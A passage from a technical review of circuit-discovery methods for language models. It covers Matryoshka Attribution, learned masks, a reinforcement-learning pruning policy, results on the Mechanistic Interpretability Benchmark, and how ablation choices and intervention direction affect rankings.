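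*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) uses the mask to select heads to remove rather than keep. It looks for heads whose removal helps a model resist adversarial prompts and penalises the number removed, so it finds heads responsible for a fault instead of a sufficient circuit. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) uses a method from Li and Janson (2024) that learns a probability of keeping each edge and a constant to replace each ablated component's output. Because the constant does as little damage as possible, it should allow smaller circuits than corrupted values do.

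### Why each size needs its own run

A finished mask describes a circuit of one size. Nearly all its weights are 0 or 1, so it can't show which of the remaining units to drop next. A smaller circuit requires another run with a higher penalty or sparsity target, and the resulting size is hard to predict from the setting. Bhaskar and colleagues used pilot runs to choose a different target for heads and blocks on different tasks, and Haider and colleagues chose λ separately for each task and model.

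Arora and colleagues trained six to nine masks per task with each method to test masks over the full range of benchmark sizes. This took about 50 times as much computation as their own method, which learns one ranking for all sizes.

The separate runs agreed quite well. On average, 97% of the units in a smaller sigmoid-mask circuit were also in the larger ones, compared with 90% for hard-concrete masks. A single ranking might therefore lose little, at least for heads and blocks, the units tested here.

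In principle, though, the best circuit of a given size need not contain the best smaller circuit. In the function ab + 0.4c, the best one-unit circuit is c, with an output of 0.4, and the best two-unit circuit is a and b, with an output of 1, so no single ranking of the units gives both.

### Matryoshka Attribution step by step

Matryoshka Attribution (MAttr), named after Russian nesting dolls, gives every unit a score that starts at 0. Each training step works as follows:

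1. Draw a budget k at random, from 1 to one less than the number of units, and pick a pair of clean and corrupted inputs.
2. Find the threshold c at which the weights σ(s + c) add up to k. Raising c raises every weight, so the program can find the right value by repeatedly halving an interval.
3. Run the model on the clean input, with each unit blended according to its weight.
4. Measure the loss, such as the logit difference with its sign reversed.
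5. Backpropagate the loss to the scores and update them.

Suppose three units have scores of 2, 0 and −2. For a budget of 1, the threshold is about −1.11 and the weights are 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. For a budget of 2, the threshold is about 1.11 and the weights are 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Each unit's weight rises with the budget and the units' ranking stays the same, so one set of scores defines a circuit of every size. MAttr needs no sparsity penalty because the budget already fixes the total weight.

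Training minimises the average loss over budgets, so budgets that are drawn more often count more. In the example ab + 0.4c, suppose the mask either keeps or removes each unit entirely and the budget is 1 or 2. If both budgets are equally likely, ranking a and b first gives an average output of 0.5, and ranking c first gives 0.4. A log-uniform distribution favours small budgets, making 1 twice as likely as 2. The averages are then 0.33 and 0.40, so c should come first. Arora and colleagues use uniform budgets by default and offer log-uniform ones for finding smaller circuits.

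### The first step as Integrated Gradients

MAttr is closely related to gradient attribution. For each unit, let x be the change in its value between corrupted and clean, multiplied by the gradient of the logit difference, with both measured in the partly ablated run. This is an I×G score for that run. When MAttr maximises the logit difference by plain gradient descent on the loss, each score changes by

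learning rate · m(1 − m) · (x − x̄)

where x̄ is an average of x over all units, weighted by m(1 − m). Subtracting x̄ centres the scores, and it follows from the fixed budget. Raising one unit's weight forces the others down, so a unit gains only if it helps more than average.

At the first step, all scores are 0 and every unit has the same weight, t = k/n, where n is the number of units. The run is therefore a blend of clean and corrupted values at fraction t, like a point on an IG path. Drawing k at random picks a random point on that path. Averaging over uniform budgets gives the theorem that Arora and colleagues prove:

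expected first update = (learning rate / 6) · (IG − average IG)

with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. In this version of IG, the gradient at t has a weight of 6t(1 − t), which is 1.5 halfway along the path and 0 at both ends. Log-uniform budgets change the weight to 2(1 − t), which emphasises the corrupted end. The path blends the units directly, so it isn't the same as blending the input embeddings.

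The table gives the IG scores under these path weights for the earlier examples, where a and b combine by OR or by AND and c separately contributes 0.4. The scores are from before centring, which doesn't affect their order.

| Budgets | a and b under OR | a and b under AND | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Log-uniform | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

Uniform budgets, like IG, don't distinguish OR from AND. Log-uniform budgets distinguish them at the first step, because the gradient is steepest near the corrupted end for OR and near the clean end for AND. For AND, c now ranks first, which is correct for a one-unit circuit. For OR, both duplicates still rank above c, so the top two units still don't form the best two-unit circuit.

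### What later steps add

After the first step the weights differ, and MAttr measures each unit's effect in a network where the units it currently ranks low are mostly ablated. In the OR example, b's effect is 1 − m_a. Once a is ahead and its weight passes 0.6, b's effect falls below c's, which is 0.4, and c starts to overtake b. Training can therefore reach the order a, c, b, which is right at every size. A single pass of IG can't do this because it never updates its scores based on the other units' ranks.

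The factor m(1 − m) also concentrates learning on units near the cutoff. It is 0.25 for a unit with a weight of 0.5 and less than 0.05 for one with a weight of 0.95. Because the budget changes at every step, the cutoff moves up and down the ranking, so learning concentrates on different units at different steps.

The gain from these later steps depends on the measure. On the benchmark's heads and blocks, switching off the learning cut MAttr's average CPR from 2.06 to 1.33, which is about IG's score, but hardly changed its compactness. So training with uniform budgets mostly improved the performance of larger circuits.

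MAttr has fewer settings to tune than other masks, but it still has some. The learning rate matters, and for neurons so does a setting of the optimiser that researchers usually leave alone. Adam, the standard optimiser for neural networks, divides each gradient by an estimate of its typical size plus a small constant, ε. On the first step, a score with gradient g moves by

learning rate · g / (|g| + ε)

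With the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, gradients of 0.01 and 0.00001 both move their scores by almost exactly the learning rate. After the first step, the scores therefore show only whether a unit helps more than average, not by how much. With ε = 0.01, the two moves are 0.5 and 0.001 times the learning rate, so the larger gradient still produces a much larger move.

The usual setting of ε worked well for heads and blocks. For neurons, Arora and colleagues found that it did worse than plain gradient descent, and that its compactness stayed below that of IG even with four times as much training. Raising ε to 0.01 fixed the problem. The usual setting probably failed because a neuron basis contains a huge number of units with tiny, noisy gradients, which this setting lets change as fast as the few units that matter.

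### Does the impossibility theorem apply?

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that complete and linear scores can't guarantee better-than-chance predictions of how a model responds to small changes. Arora and colleagues argue that the theorem doesn't apply to MAttr because its scores are neither complete nor linear. They aren't complete because adding 5 to every score would lower the threshold by 5 and leave every mask unchanged, so the sum of the scores can't represent the change in output. They aren't linear because if MAttr ran on a single unit, the budget would fix that unit's weight and its score would stay at 0. A linear method would then have to give a score of 0 to every unit in a sum of separate functions, one per unit, but MAttr does not.

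This argument is correct but doesn't establish much. Subtracting the average from ordinary IG scores also makes them neither complete nor linear, yet the centred scores contain no information that the originals lacked, so they can't support a prediction that the originals couldn't. MAttr's first step produces centred scores of this kind.

Their stronger argument is that MAttr follows Bilodeau and colleagues' recommendation to choose a concrete task and optimise for it directly. MAttr trains on the loss of partly ablated networks, so its ranking is informative about the effects of ablation, which is what circuit researchers ask about. MAttr doesn't test small changes to a unit, so the ranking may not predict their effects.

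The loss can also come from sampled rewards. In one experiment by Arora and colleagues that used such a loss, MAttr's ranking isolated a trained behaviour in 1–2% of a model's weights while preserving general abilities. Expected gradients failed to do this with the same loss.

### A policy that prunes circuits

Mask learning starts from scratch for each behaviour. Khadka tried to learn the search procedure itself, so that it could carry over to new behaviours. In this method, MechRL, a separate policy network removes edges from GPT-2 small one decision at a time.

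The policy can't handle all 32,000 edges, so EAP-IG first ranks them and the policy starts from the top 3,000. Its state, meaning the information it has at each decision, includes every edge's EAP-IG score and rank, the layers and types of parts it connects, which edges remain, and the circuit's current faithfulness. It has three kinds of action:

- stop and return the current circuit
- cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 chosen edges
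- cut every remaining edge that leaves one head or block

The policy cannot restore an edge after cutting it. When it cuts several edges in one step, it chooses them one by one and rescores the remaining edges after each choice, which helps it avoid removing two edges that matter only together. One forward pass on each prompt then measures the new faithfulness.

The reward for an action is the resulting change in

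(1 − k/3,000) − 5 · max(0, target − faithfulness)

where k is the number of edges left and the target is the faithfulness of the full 3,000-edge set. Cutting 30 edges earns 0.01. If faithfulness is already below the target, a further drop of 0.002 cancels that gain. Like the loss for a mask, this balances size against performance, but the policy learns from measured rewards and needs no gradient through GPT-2.

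Khadka trained one policy on twelve behaviours: four versions each of indirect objects, year completion and code documentation. Khadka then froze the policy and used it to prune circuits for seven new behaviours, making several attempts at each and keeping the most faithful circuit. In a warm start, Khadka also trained the policy briefly on the new behaviour. The table gives the number of edges in each of these circuits and in the smallest circuits from ACDC and EAP-IG that reached a faithfulness of 0.9.

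| New behaviour | Frozen policy | After warm start | ACDC | EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered pronouns | 628 | 390 | 67 | 100 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 480 | 440 | 163 | 700 |
| Acronyms | 491 | 445 | 103 | 100 |
| Simple syllogisms | 1,175 | 290 | 108 | not reached |
| Opposite syllogisms | 779 | 700 | 155 | 2,000 |
| Countries' capitals | 753 | 650 | not reached | 3,000 |
| Multiple choice | 819 | 700 | 217 | 2,000 |

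For gendered pronouns, faithfulness was above 0.99 both before and after the warm start. Four of the frozen policy's circuits had faithfulness below 0.9, and the lowest was simple syllogisms at 0.83. The warm start raised that circuit's faithfulness to 0.92 while removing three quarters of its edges.

The policy seems to have learned something general. Policies trained from random settings for more than twice as long as the warm start still produced circuits 1.3 to 3.3 times larger. But the EAP-IG shortlist did much of the pruning by discarding nine tenths of the edges, and the policy can never recover an edge that the shortlist left out. Khadka had to exclude one well-known behaviour, the copying of repeated sequences, because a faithful circuit needed a shortlist of about 16,000 edges.

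Khadka concedes that the policy does worse than separate searches on both circuit size and computation. ACDC found smaller circuits on nine of the ten behaviours in the full comparison, and selecting edges from EAP-IG scores takes far less computation. The frozen policy needs about 2,500 forward passes per behaviour, compared with an average of about 8,300 for ACDC, but training it took about 600,000. At those rates, it would have to prune roughly a hundred behaviours before its total computation, including training, matched ACDC's, and its circuits would still be larger. A warm start adds about 40,000 passes per behaviour, more than ACDC needs for any of the ten.

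### Searching for subsets and scoring units

MechRL and Integrated Policy Gradient (IPG) both use policy gradients. IPG turns the gradient into a score for each unit, whereas MechRL uses it only to train the pruning network and produces a set of edges.

This kind of search can respond to interactions that a single set of scores misses. After MechRL cuts one of two duplicate edges, the next state shows that faithfulness has held up and that the other duplicate is still there, so the policy can learn to keep it. IPG can't do this because it moves all the units along its path together.

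Scores are more convenient when a researcher doesn't know how large the circuit should be. One IPG or MAttr ranking gives a circuit at every size, while MechRL returns a circuit whose size depends on when the policy stops. Drawing a full faithfulness curve for MechRL would require searches with different targets, and because cuts are permanent, an early mistake affects every smaller circuit in the same search.

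## Comparisons on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Researchers have tested most of the gradient and mask-learning methods on the same tasks, the circuit-localisation track of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in April 2025. Matryoshka Attribution (MAttr) scores far higher than every other method on CPR, the track's main score. But Integrated Gradients (IG) does about as well as MAttr or better when methods are compared by how few units a circuit needs to give the right answer.

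### Tasks, models and rules

The track has four tasks. Two are well studied: indirect object identification and adding or subtracting numbers of up to two digits. Mueller and colleagues chose the other two because hardly anyone had looked for circuits in them. One consists of multiple-choice questions that contain their own answer, such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?" with four lettered options. The other uses real school science questions in the same format, from the easy and harder parts of the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC).

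The four models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, Gemma-2 with 2 billion and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. A model is tested on a task only if it performs the task reasonably well, which leaves twelve model-task pairs, counting addition and subtraction separately. Llama accounts for six of them and GPT-2 small for one. Only Llama is tested on arithmetic. GPT-2 small is bad at it, and Qwen and Gemma write numbers one digit at a time, but the benchmark scores only a single next token.

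Every prompt has a fixed corrupted version. In the indirect-object task, a third name replaces the repeated one. Arithmetic prompts get different numbers, and multiple-choice prompts get different option letters or a different option order. The benchmark sets everything outside the circuit to its value on the corrupted input and computes faithfulness from the logit difference.

Researchers develop their methods on training and validation prompts and can check them on a public test set. To enter the leaderboard, they upload their scores or circuits for evaluation on a private test set. The private set's indirect-object sentences contain names and objects that don't appear in the public training or test data, which makes it harder to win by fitting particular prompts. Some of the datasets are small, such as the questions about coloured objects, which have only 110 training prompts and 50 in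 each test set.

A circuit can be a set of edges or a set of nodes (attention heads, MLP blocks and the input). To put both on one scale, Mueller and colleagues measure the size of every circuit in edges. A head counts as all the edges that leave it, and one of the d numbers in its output counts as 1/d of that.

### The first results

The table shows Mueller and colleagues' public test results, averaged over the model–task pairs, with addition and subtraction combined. Higher CPR and lower CMD (the distance from the full model) are better. The node methods score each number in a part's output separately, because a whole head or block would often exceed the smallest circuit sizes.

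| Method | Units | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blending the inputs | edges | 1.62 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, blending the activations | edges | 1.32 | 0.09 |
| IG | nodes | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| EAP (I×G for edges) | edges | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| I×G | nodes | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Information flow routes | edges | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Random ranking | edges | 0.27 | 0.72 |

Averaging the gradient along a path raised CPR substantially for both edges and nodes. Node circuits did poorly on CMD, which Mueller and colleagues attribute to the many edges that each node adds to a circuit. The information flow routes method makes no interventions and keeps an edge if the sender's output resembles the receiver's input. On average, it did slightly better than the random ranking.

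These results come from methods that used corrupted values to compute the scores. When EAP used mean values instead, its average CPR fell to 0.47 and its CMD rose to 0.19. Part of this difference comes from the evaluation, which also replaces units with corrupted values.

The benchmark includes only one mask-learning method, Li and Janson's, which learns a probability of keeping each edge. It needed too much memory for the larger models, so it has results for only three pairs of model and task. On the indirect-object task, its CPR was 0.96 for GPT-2 small and 0.98 for Qwen, compared with 2.01 and 1.91 for EAP-IG. Both methods had a CMD of 0.03 on both models. The mask is trained to match the model's predictions, and a perfect match would have a CPR of 0.999, so its lower CPR is not a failure.

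Patching every edge separately measures each effect instead of estimating it, but it did not always score best. It had the highest CPR for indirect objects in GPT-2 small, at 2.28, but reached only 1.19 in Qwen, where EAP-IG reached 1.91. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. Patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and it tests edges one at a time, which may not predict what happens when many edges change together.

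The benchmark also includes a small transformer trained to do the indirect-object task with a known circuit. The score on this model is how often a method ranks a true circuit edge above an edge from outside the circuit, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. EAP-IG with blended activations did best at 0.81, while the version with blended inputs, which did best on the ordinary models, scored 0.71. EAP scored 0.73, the learned mask 0.74 and exact patching 0.28, well below chance. A single toy model is weak evidence, but the methods clearly rank differently on it than in the table.

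### How to turn scores into a circuit

A circuit depends on the selection rule as well as on the scores. Mueller and colleagues keep the units with the highest signed scores when they measure CPR, and those with the largest absolute scores when they measure CMD. For indirect objects in GPT-2 small, selecting units by EAP-IG's signed scores gives a CPR of 2.01. Selecting by absolute scores gives a CMD of 0.03, so the CPR of those circuits must be within 0.03 of 0.999. The same scores can produce circuits that roughly double the model's preference or match it.

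The choice of rule also explains why EAP is far behind EAP-IG on CPR in the table but almost level with it on CMD. For indirect objects in Qwen, EAP's signed ranking had a CPR of 0.27, about the same as a random ranking. Its absolute ranking had a CMD of 0.16, compared with 0.72 for a random ranking. EAP had apparently found most of the important edges but given some essential ones a negative score, which put them last in the signed ranking.

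Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits in a 2025 competition at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing language models, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. Their work included selection and combining scores.

Yaniv Nikankin's team still scored edges with EAP-IG but changed how it selected them. EAP-IG can give the same edge a positive score on some prompts and a negative one on others, so the team resampled the training data many times, recomputed the scores, and discarded edges whose sign was unstable. It then filled a fixed share of the circuit with the highest positive scores and the rest with the largest absolute scores, a compromise between the two rules above. Finally, it replaced the greedy choice of edges with integer linear programming, which searches for the best combination of keep-or-drop decisions.

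The team reported CPR for nine columns of results, with addition and subtraction combined. Its method averaged 1.74, compared with 1.68 for ordinary EAP-IG, and did better on seven of the nine. On CMD it did better on three, worse on three and the same on three. It did much worse on the coloured-object questions in Llama, where its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG. So careful selection brought a small, fairly consistent gain in CPR, while switching between signed and absolute scores could change CPR by a factor of two.

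In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined methods instead. Their parallel ensemble averages each edge's scores from EAP and the two versions of EAP-IG. Their sequential ensemble starts Edge Pruning from EAP-IG's scores. A hybrid averages all four sets of scores. The team entered results for three model–task pairs, and the table gives each entry's CPR on the private test set.

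| Entry | Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | Indirect objects, Qwen | Coloured objects, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blending the inputs | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| Nikankin's team | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 |
| Parallel ensemble | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 |
| Sequential ensemble | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |
| Path scoring | 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

Averaging several methods can produce a better ranking than any of them produces alone. For indirect objects in Qwen, the three methods in the parallel ensemble had CPRs of 0.26, 1.63 and 1.63 separately, and 1.88 together. On the coloured-object questions, the same average did worse than EAP-IG alone. The hybrid was best or joint best in all three columns, but its lead in the last one was only 0.03. Three columns are too few to say whether ensembles help in general.

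The path-scoring entry, from Brunello and colleagues, measures the effect of a whole route from input to output instead of a single edge. It performed strongly in GPT-2 small but was close to random for indirect objects in Qwen.

### Retuned baselines and equal budgets

In September 2026, Arora and colleagues published a much broader comparison to test MAttr. They reran and tuned the main gradient methods rather than copying published scores, and added newer methods such as AttnLRP and GIM. The table shows results for heads and blocks on the benchmark's validation prompts, averaged over all twelve model–task pairs. Compactness is the score that gives equal weight to every doubling of circuit size.

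| Method | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| MAttr | 2.06 | 0.48 |
| Sigmoid mask, one size | 1.48 | 0.31 |
| Hard-concrete mask, one size | 1.35 | 0.36 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 | 0.43 |
| GIM | 1.31 | 0.42 |
| Expected gradients | 1.31 | 0.46 |
| IG, ten steps | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| Exact patching, one unit at a time | 1.15 | 0.41 |
| IG, five steps | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| RelP | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| I×G | 0.46 | 0.15 |

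Mueller and colleagues had used five steps for IG. Increasing this to ten raised IG's CPR by 0.48, which is larger than the gap between ten-step IG and any other method in the table except MAttr and the two weakest. Thirty steps brought no further gain. On edges, going from five steps to ten raised CPR only from 1.56 to 1.61.

RelP found small circuits of neurons for verb agreement but did badly on attention heads and blocks. Freezing the attention weights can't fully explain this, because restoring the ordinary gradient through the queries and keys raised RelP's CPR only to 0.85.

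MAttr outperformed the gradient-based alternatives without using more computation. On heads and blocks, it trained for 500 steps with one backward pass each, while ten-step IG used 1,000 to 10,000 backward passes, depending on the task. The two learned masks trained for 3,000 steps. Exact patching took 63,000 to 144,000 forward passes and still produced a worse ranking than ten-step IG. On edges, MAttr trained for 5,000 steps, which is within IG's range.

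Each mask in the table comes from a single run. With a separate run for every circuit size, which takes much more compute, both mask methods reached a CPR of about 1.85 on the public test set, compared with 2.06 for MAttr.

MAttr's lead is unlikely to be due to chance, according to paired Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, which check whether the differences between two methods consistently favor one of them. On heads and blocks, MAttr had a higher CPR than 17 of 18 rivals on all twelve pairs. The exception was the hard-concrete mask with a separate run per size, which MAttr beat on ten. After correction for multiple comparisons, all 18 differences were significant at the 5% level, with p-values of 0.027 for the exception and 0.009 for the others. MAttr also won every comparison on edges. Winning on all twelve pairs gives the lowest p-value this test can produce, so the CPR result is as clear as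 the benchmark allows. The tests did not cover compactness.

When MAttr was trained with three different random seeds, its average CPR had a standard deviation of only 0.04. Individual results varied more. On the harder science questions in Llama, the seed used for the headline figures gave a CPR of 2.99, but the average over three seeds was 2.50.

### Results in finer bases

Arora and colleagues also extended the benchmark to MLP neurons and to sparse-autoencoder features of the MLP blocks' outputs, counting each unit separately at every token. They tested these units in Llama on eight tasks: the four kinds of verb-agreement sentence from their earlier work on neurons, plus Feucht and colleagues' questions about addition, hours, months and weekdays. Every trained method had 5,000 backward passes, as did ten-step IG, which used ten on each of 500 examples.

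The next table compares MAttr at its default settings with ten-step IG. The first two rows are averages over the original twelve pairs, and the last two are averages over the eight new tasks.

| Basis | CPR: IG | CPR: MAttr | Compactness: IG | Compactness: MAttr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks | 1.30 | 2.06 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Edges | 1.61 | 6.59 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| MLP neurons | 1.47 | 6.22 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
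| Sparse-autoencoder features | 1.20 | 5.83 | 0.57 | 0.47 |

MAttr has a higher CPR than IG in every basis, and its CPR is about four times IG's or more in the three finer bases. Their compactness is nearly equal for heads and blocks, and IG does better on compactness in the other bases. Scoring attention heads together with MLP neurons gives much the same result as scoring neurons alone, with compactness of 0.60 for IG and 0.55 for MAttr.

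MAttr's default training explains part of this. It draws budgets uniformly, so only about one step in a hundred trains a circuit with less than 1% of the units, but sizes between 0.1% and 1% account for a third of the weight in compactness.

Arora and colleagues therefore also trained MAttr with log-uniform budgets. Compactness rose to 0.92 on edges, 0.62 on neurons and 0.58 on features, roughly level with IG on edges and slightly ahead on the other two. CPR fell to 3.90 on neurons and 3.73 on features, still well above IG's, and only to 6.29 on edges. For finding a small circuit, the better choices are therefore MAttr with log-uniform budgets or IG, which needs no training and has no learning rate to tune.

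The other learned masks show that CPR can be misleading by itself. On MLP neurons, the sigmoid mask had a CPR of 4.76, more than three times IG's, but a compactness of 0.25, less than half of IG's. Even I×G, with a CPR of 1.49, had a compactness of 0.48. A researcher who looked only at CPR would choose the sigmoid mask, even though its small circuits give the wrong answer much more often.

As a separate check, Arora and colleagues counted how many of the known neurons from Feucht and colleagues each method ranked near the top. MAttr matched or beat IG, as long as it used plain gradient descent or the larger value of Adam's ε. The sigmoid and hard-concrete masks did no better than a random ranking, even though they had high CPR on the same tasks.

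### Where the rankings differ

The weaker gradient methods rank attention heads similarly to the stronger methods, but they rank MLP blocks differently. Arora and colleagues measured this similarity by rank correlation, averaged over the benchmark's tasks. Exact patching, expected gradients, AttnLRP and the learned masks produced rankings similar to MAttr's.

Misplacing even one block can make a circuit fail. In GPT-2 small, Qwen and Gemma, I×G had a CPR of 0.25 on indirect object identification, no better than a random ranking. It probably ranked an essential component in the bottom half, and the disagreement over MLP blocks suggests that this component was an MLP block.

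Agreement about heads has exceptions too. MAttr, AttnLRP and the learned masks give a high score to head 6 in layer 9 (counting from zero), one of the name movers that Wang and colleagues identified in GPT-2 small. IG, expected gradients and exact patching all rank it among the least useful heads. All the methods rank head 2 in layer 11 very low, though Wang and colleagues classed it as a backup name mover. A head in a published circuit evidently doesn't always help when a researcher keeps the top-ranked units and ablates the rest.

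The rankings carry over between related tasks. Arora and colleagues used MAttr's ranking for one task to build circuits for another, and the rankings transferred well among subtraction, addition and questions about months. In Llama, head 13 in layer 15 and head 21 in layer 16 ranked high for all three tasks.

### What a CPR of 5.6 means

In September 2026, MAttr's edge ranking was first on the official leaderboard, which uses the private test set. Its average CPR was 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. On individual model-task pairs, MAttr scored 46% to 343% higher than the runner-up.

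Circuits that matched the model perfectly at every size would score only 0.999, so these circuits exaggerate the model's behaviour instead of reproducing it. For example, a score of 5.6 could result if faithfulness is about 7 at every size up to half of the edges, then falls to 1 when all the edges are present.

On the indirect-object task, the full GPT-2 small model has an average logit difference of 3.80 in Hanna and colleagues' data, so it gives the right name about 45 times the probability of the wrong one. A circuit with a faithfulness of 5.6 would have a logit difference of about 21, making the right name more than a billion times as likely. MAttr's edge circuits for this task score even higher, with an average CPR of 10.59 on the validation prompts.

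The exaggeration probably comes from leaving out units that work against the right answer. A finer basis lets a method separate helpful units from harmful ones more precisely, which would explain why MAttr's CPR is about 2 on heads and blocks and about 6 on edges and neurons.

The leaderboard's winner, MAttr, is therefore not the most faithful method. Its CPR of 5.6 implies a CMD of at least 4.6. A random ranking has a CMD of about 0.7, because circuits that do nothing are closer to the model than circuits that overshoot this far. The runner-up's circuits also overshoot, and their CMD must be at least 0.95. MAttr's high CPR is still evidence that it is very good at separating units that support the right answer from units that oppose it.

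The leaderboard doesn't correct for overshoot. Besides the plain average, it lists an average taken after passing each result through a sigmoid, so that no single task can dominate. The sigmoid turns a CPR of 1 into 0.73, 1.95 into 0.88 and 5.6 into 0.996. This shrinks the gaps between entries, but the circuits that overshoot most still rank first.

MAttr can be trained without rewarding overshoot. Its default objective is to maximise the logit difference, which directly rewards exaggeration, but Arora and colleagues also trained it to minimise either KL divergence from the full model or CMD. Over ten tasks, using heads and blocks, average CPR fell from 1.67 to 0.98 with KL divergence and 0.96 with CMD, while average compactness stayed at 0.52. Circuits that closely match the full model should score near 1, though overshoot at some sizes could also offset shortfalls at others in these averages.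 Both versions would rank poorly by CPR on the leaderboard, even though their small circuits give the right answer as often as the default version's.

### No test of sampled reasoning

Every task in the track ends in one token and is scored by a logit difference, which can be differentiated directly, so a policy gradient has no advantage. In none of the tasks does a model write out its reasoning before its final answer is graded. The leaderboard therefore provides no evidence for or against Integrated Policy Gradient, and MAttr's first place does not show which method would find the units behind a long chain of sampled reasoning.

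## How far the comparisons can be trusted

MAttr's lead on CPR is too consistent to be due to chance, but a significance test shows only that the result would probably recur under the same test conditions. Those conditions include one kind of ablation, one direction of testing and one corrupted version of each prompt. Changing them can change which units look important, and sometimes which method looks best.

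### The value that replaces a unit

Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which ablating a unit can harm a model. Deletion is the loss of the information about the prompt that the unit passed to later layers, and only this loss measures the unit's importance. Spoofing is damage from the replacement value itself, which may make later layers process the prompt as if it were a different one or push the network into a state that never occurred in training.

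Their remedy, optimal ablation, replaces the unit's value with the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(model with the unit fixed at a, full model)

Here L measures the distance between two predictions, the average is over the task's prompts, and gradient descent finds a*, usually starting from the unit's mean. Like a*, zeros, means and values from randomly chosen prompts carry no information about the current prompt, so they delete just as much information. The damage from a random replacement is an average over the values it might take, so at least one constant does no more damage. Any damage beyond that of the best constant must therefore be spoofing.

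Li and Janson ablated the heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small one at a time on indirect object identification.

| Replacement value | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's (median unit) | Rank correlation with corrupted-run ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Value from a random prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Mean over corrupted prompts | 31.7% | 0.833 |
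| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |
| Value from the corrupted run | 88.9% | 1 |

For the median unit, spoofing accounts for about nine tenths of the damage from zeroing and two thirds of the damage from replacing the unit's value with its mean. The ranking of the most important units also depends on the replacement value, and the rankings produced by zeroing and by corrupted-run values are only moderately similar.

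The small damage from optimal ablation follows from its definition, so it is not evidence that the method is better. The correlation of 0.907 supports the method only if one already trusts corrupted-run values. Those values depend on the prompt and can leave useful information in place, such as the fact that a name should come next. Optimal ablation is most attractive for behaviours that have no natural corrupted prompt. It is awkward for circuit search because the best constant for one unit depends on which others are ablated, so ACDC and EAP would have to refit the constants for every candidate circuit.

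These results concern single units, but the ranking of the attribution methods can also change with the kind of ablation. Arora and colleagues repeated their comparison with zeros in place of corrupted values, both when training MAttr and when testing the circuits. MAttr again did well in every basis. The gradient methods that had been strong with corrupted values did much worse, and AttnLRP, previously about level with expected gradients, now scored far higher than expected gradients. One possible reason is that AttnLRP halves the gradients of products, which is exact only for a zero baseline.

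Zeroing also made the check against known neurons less stable. For questions about months, MAttr found most of the known neurons when it trained with the Adam optimiser but not with plain gradient descent, although both had worked with corrupted values. So MAttr still performs strongly when the ablation changes, but the methods below it change order.

### Adding corruption and removing it

The benchmark keeps the top-ranked units clean and corrupts the rest. A reverse test would corrupt the top-ranked units and check whether the model switches to the corrupted prompt's answer. Arora and colleagues trained one version of MAttr for each test. The version trained for the reverse test did better on that test and worse on the standard scores. Part of MAttr's advantage over gradient methods may therefore come from training on the same kind of intervention that the evaluation uses.

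Direction matters even more for exact patching. Ranking heads and blocks by the damage from corrupting each one in a clean run gave an average CPR of 1.15. Ranking them by how much restoring each one helps a corrupted run gave about 0.28, roughly the score of a random ranking. Both procedures measure effects exactly, but only the first produces useful circuits for this test.

Interactions between units can explain such a gap. If two units work only together, corrupting either one does damage, but restoring only one has no effect. If either unit is enough, restoring one helps, but corrupting only one does no damage. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* uses this difference to classify the edges leading into each part of a network. It finds one circuit by adding corruption to a clean run and another, of about the same size, by removing corruption from a corrupted run. Edges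 found only by adding corruption are classed as AND edges, those found only by removing it as OR edges, and those in both circuits as additive.

The paper checked its AND, OR and additive labels on GPT-2 small by deleting one or two edges into the same part, 30 times for each part. Deleting two AND edges did about as much damage as deleting one. Deleting a single OR edge did very little damage, and deleting two additive edges did clearly more than deleting one. On the indirect-object task, almost all OR edges came from heads with the same role in the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand, while AND edges usually came from heads with different roles. One would expect this pattern if OR edges come from heads that back each other up and AND edges come from heads that perform steps that depend on each other.

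The sorting goes wrong if one circuit is much larger than the other, because additive edges missing from the smaller circuit then look like AND or OR edges. It also can't detect other interactions, such as an output that requires exactly one of two units. But it adds little computation, since each search method only has to run in both directions.

The smallest faithful circuit contains every AND edge, every additive edge and one edge from each OR group, but the task does not determine which one.

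### When several small subsets are right

In the earlier example where c adds to an OR of a and b, the subsets {a, c} and {b, c} both reproduce the full output, and neither contains an unnecessary unit. If a researcher's reference answer were {a, c}, a method that returned {b, c} would be scored as only half right, even though its circuit is equally good. Faithfulness scores avoid this problem because they test what a circuit does, not which units it contains. The problem affects comparisons with hand-found circuits, lists of known neurons and the ablation-based reference set that favoured IPG over IG.

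In *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning*, Tsui, Ye and colleagues (2026) try to find all the minimal subsets instead of one. In their method, MWRL, a policy proposes subsets and a verifier checks only whether each one is sufficient. The difficulty is designing the reward.

Three common kinds of objective provably can't solve this problem in general. For any network with at least three units, each kind has some case with two or more minimal subsets in which it targets the wrong collection.

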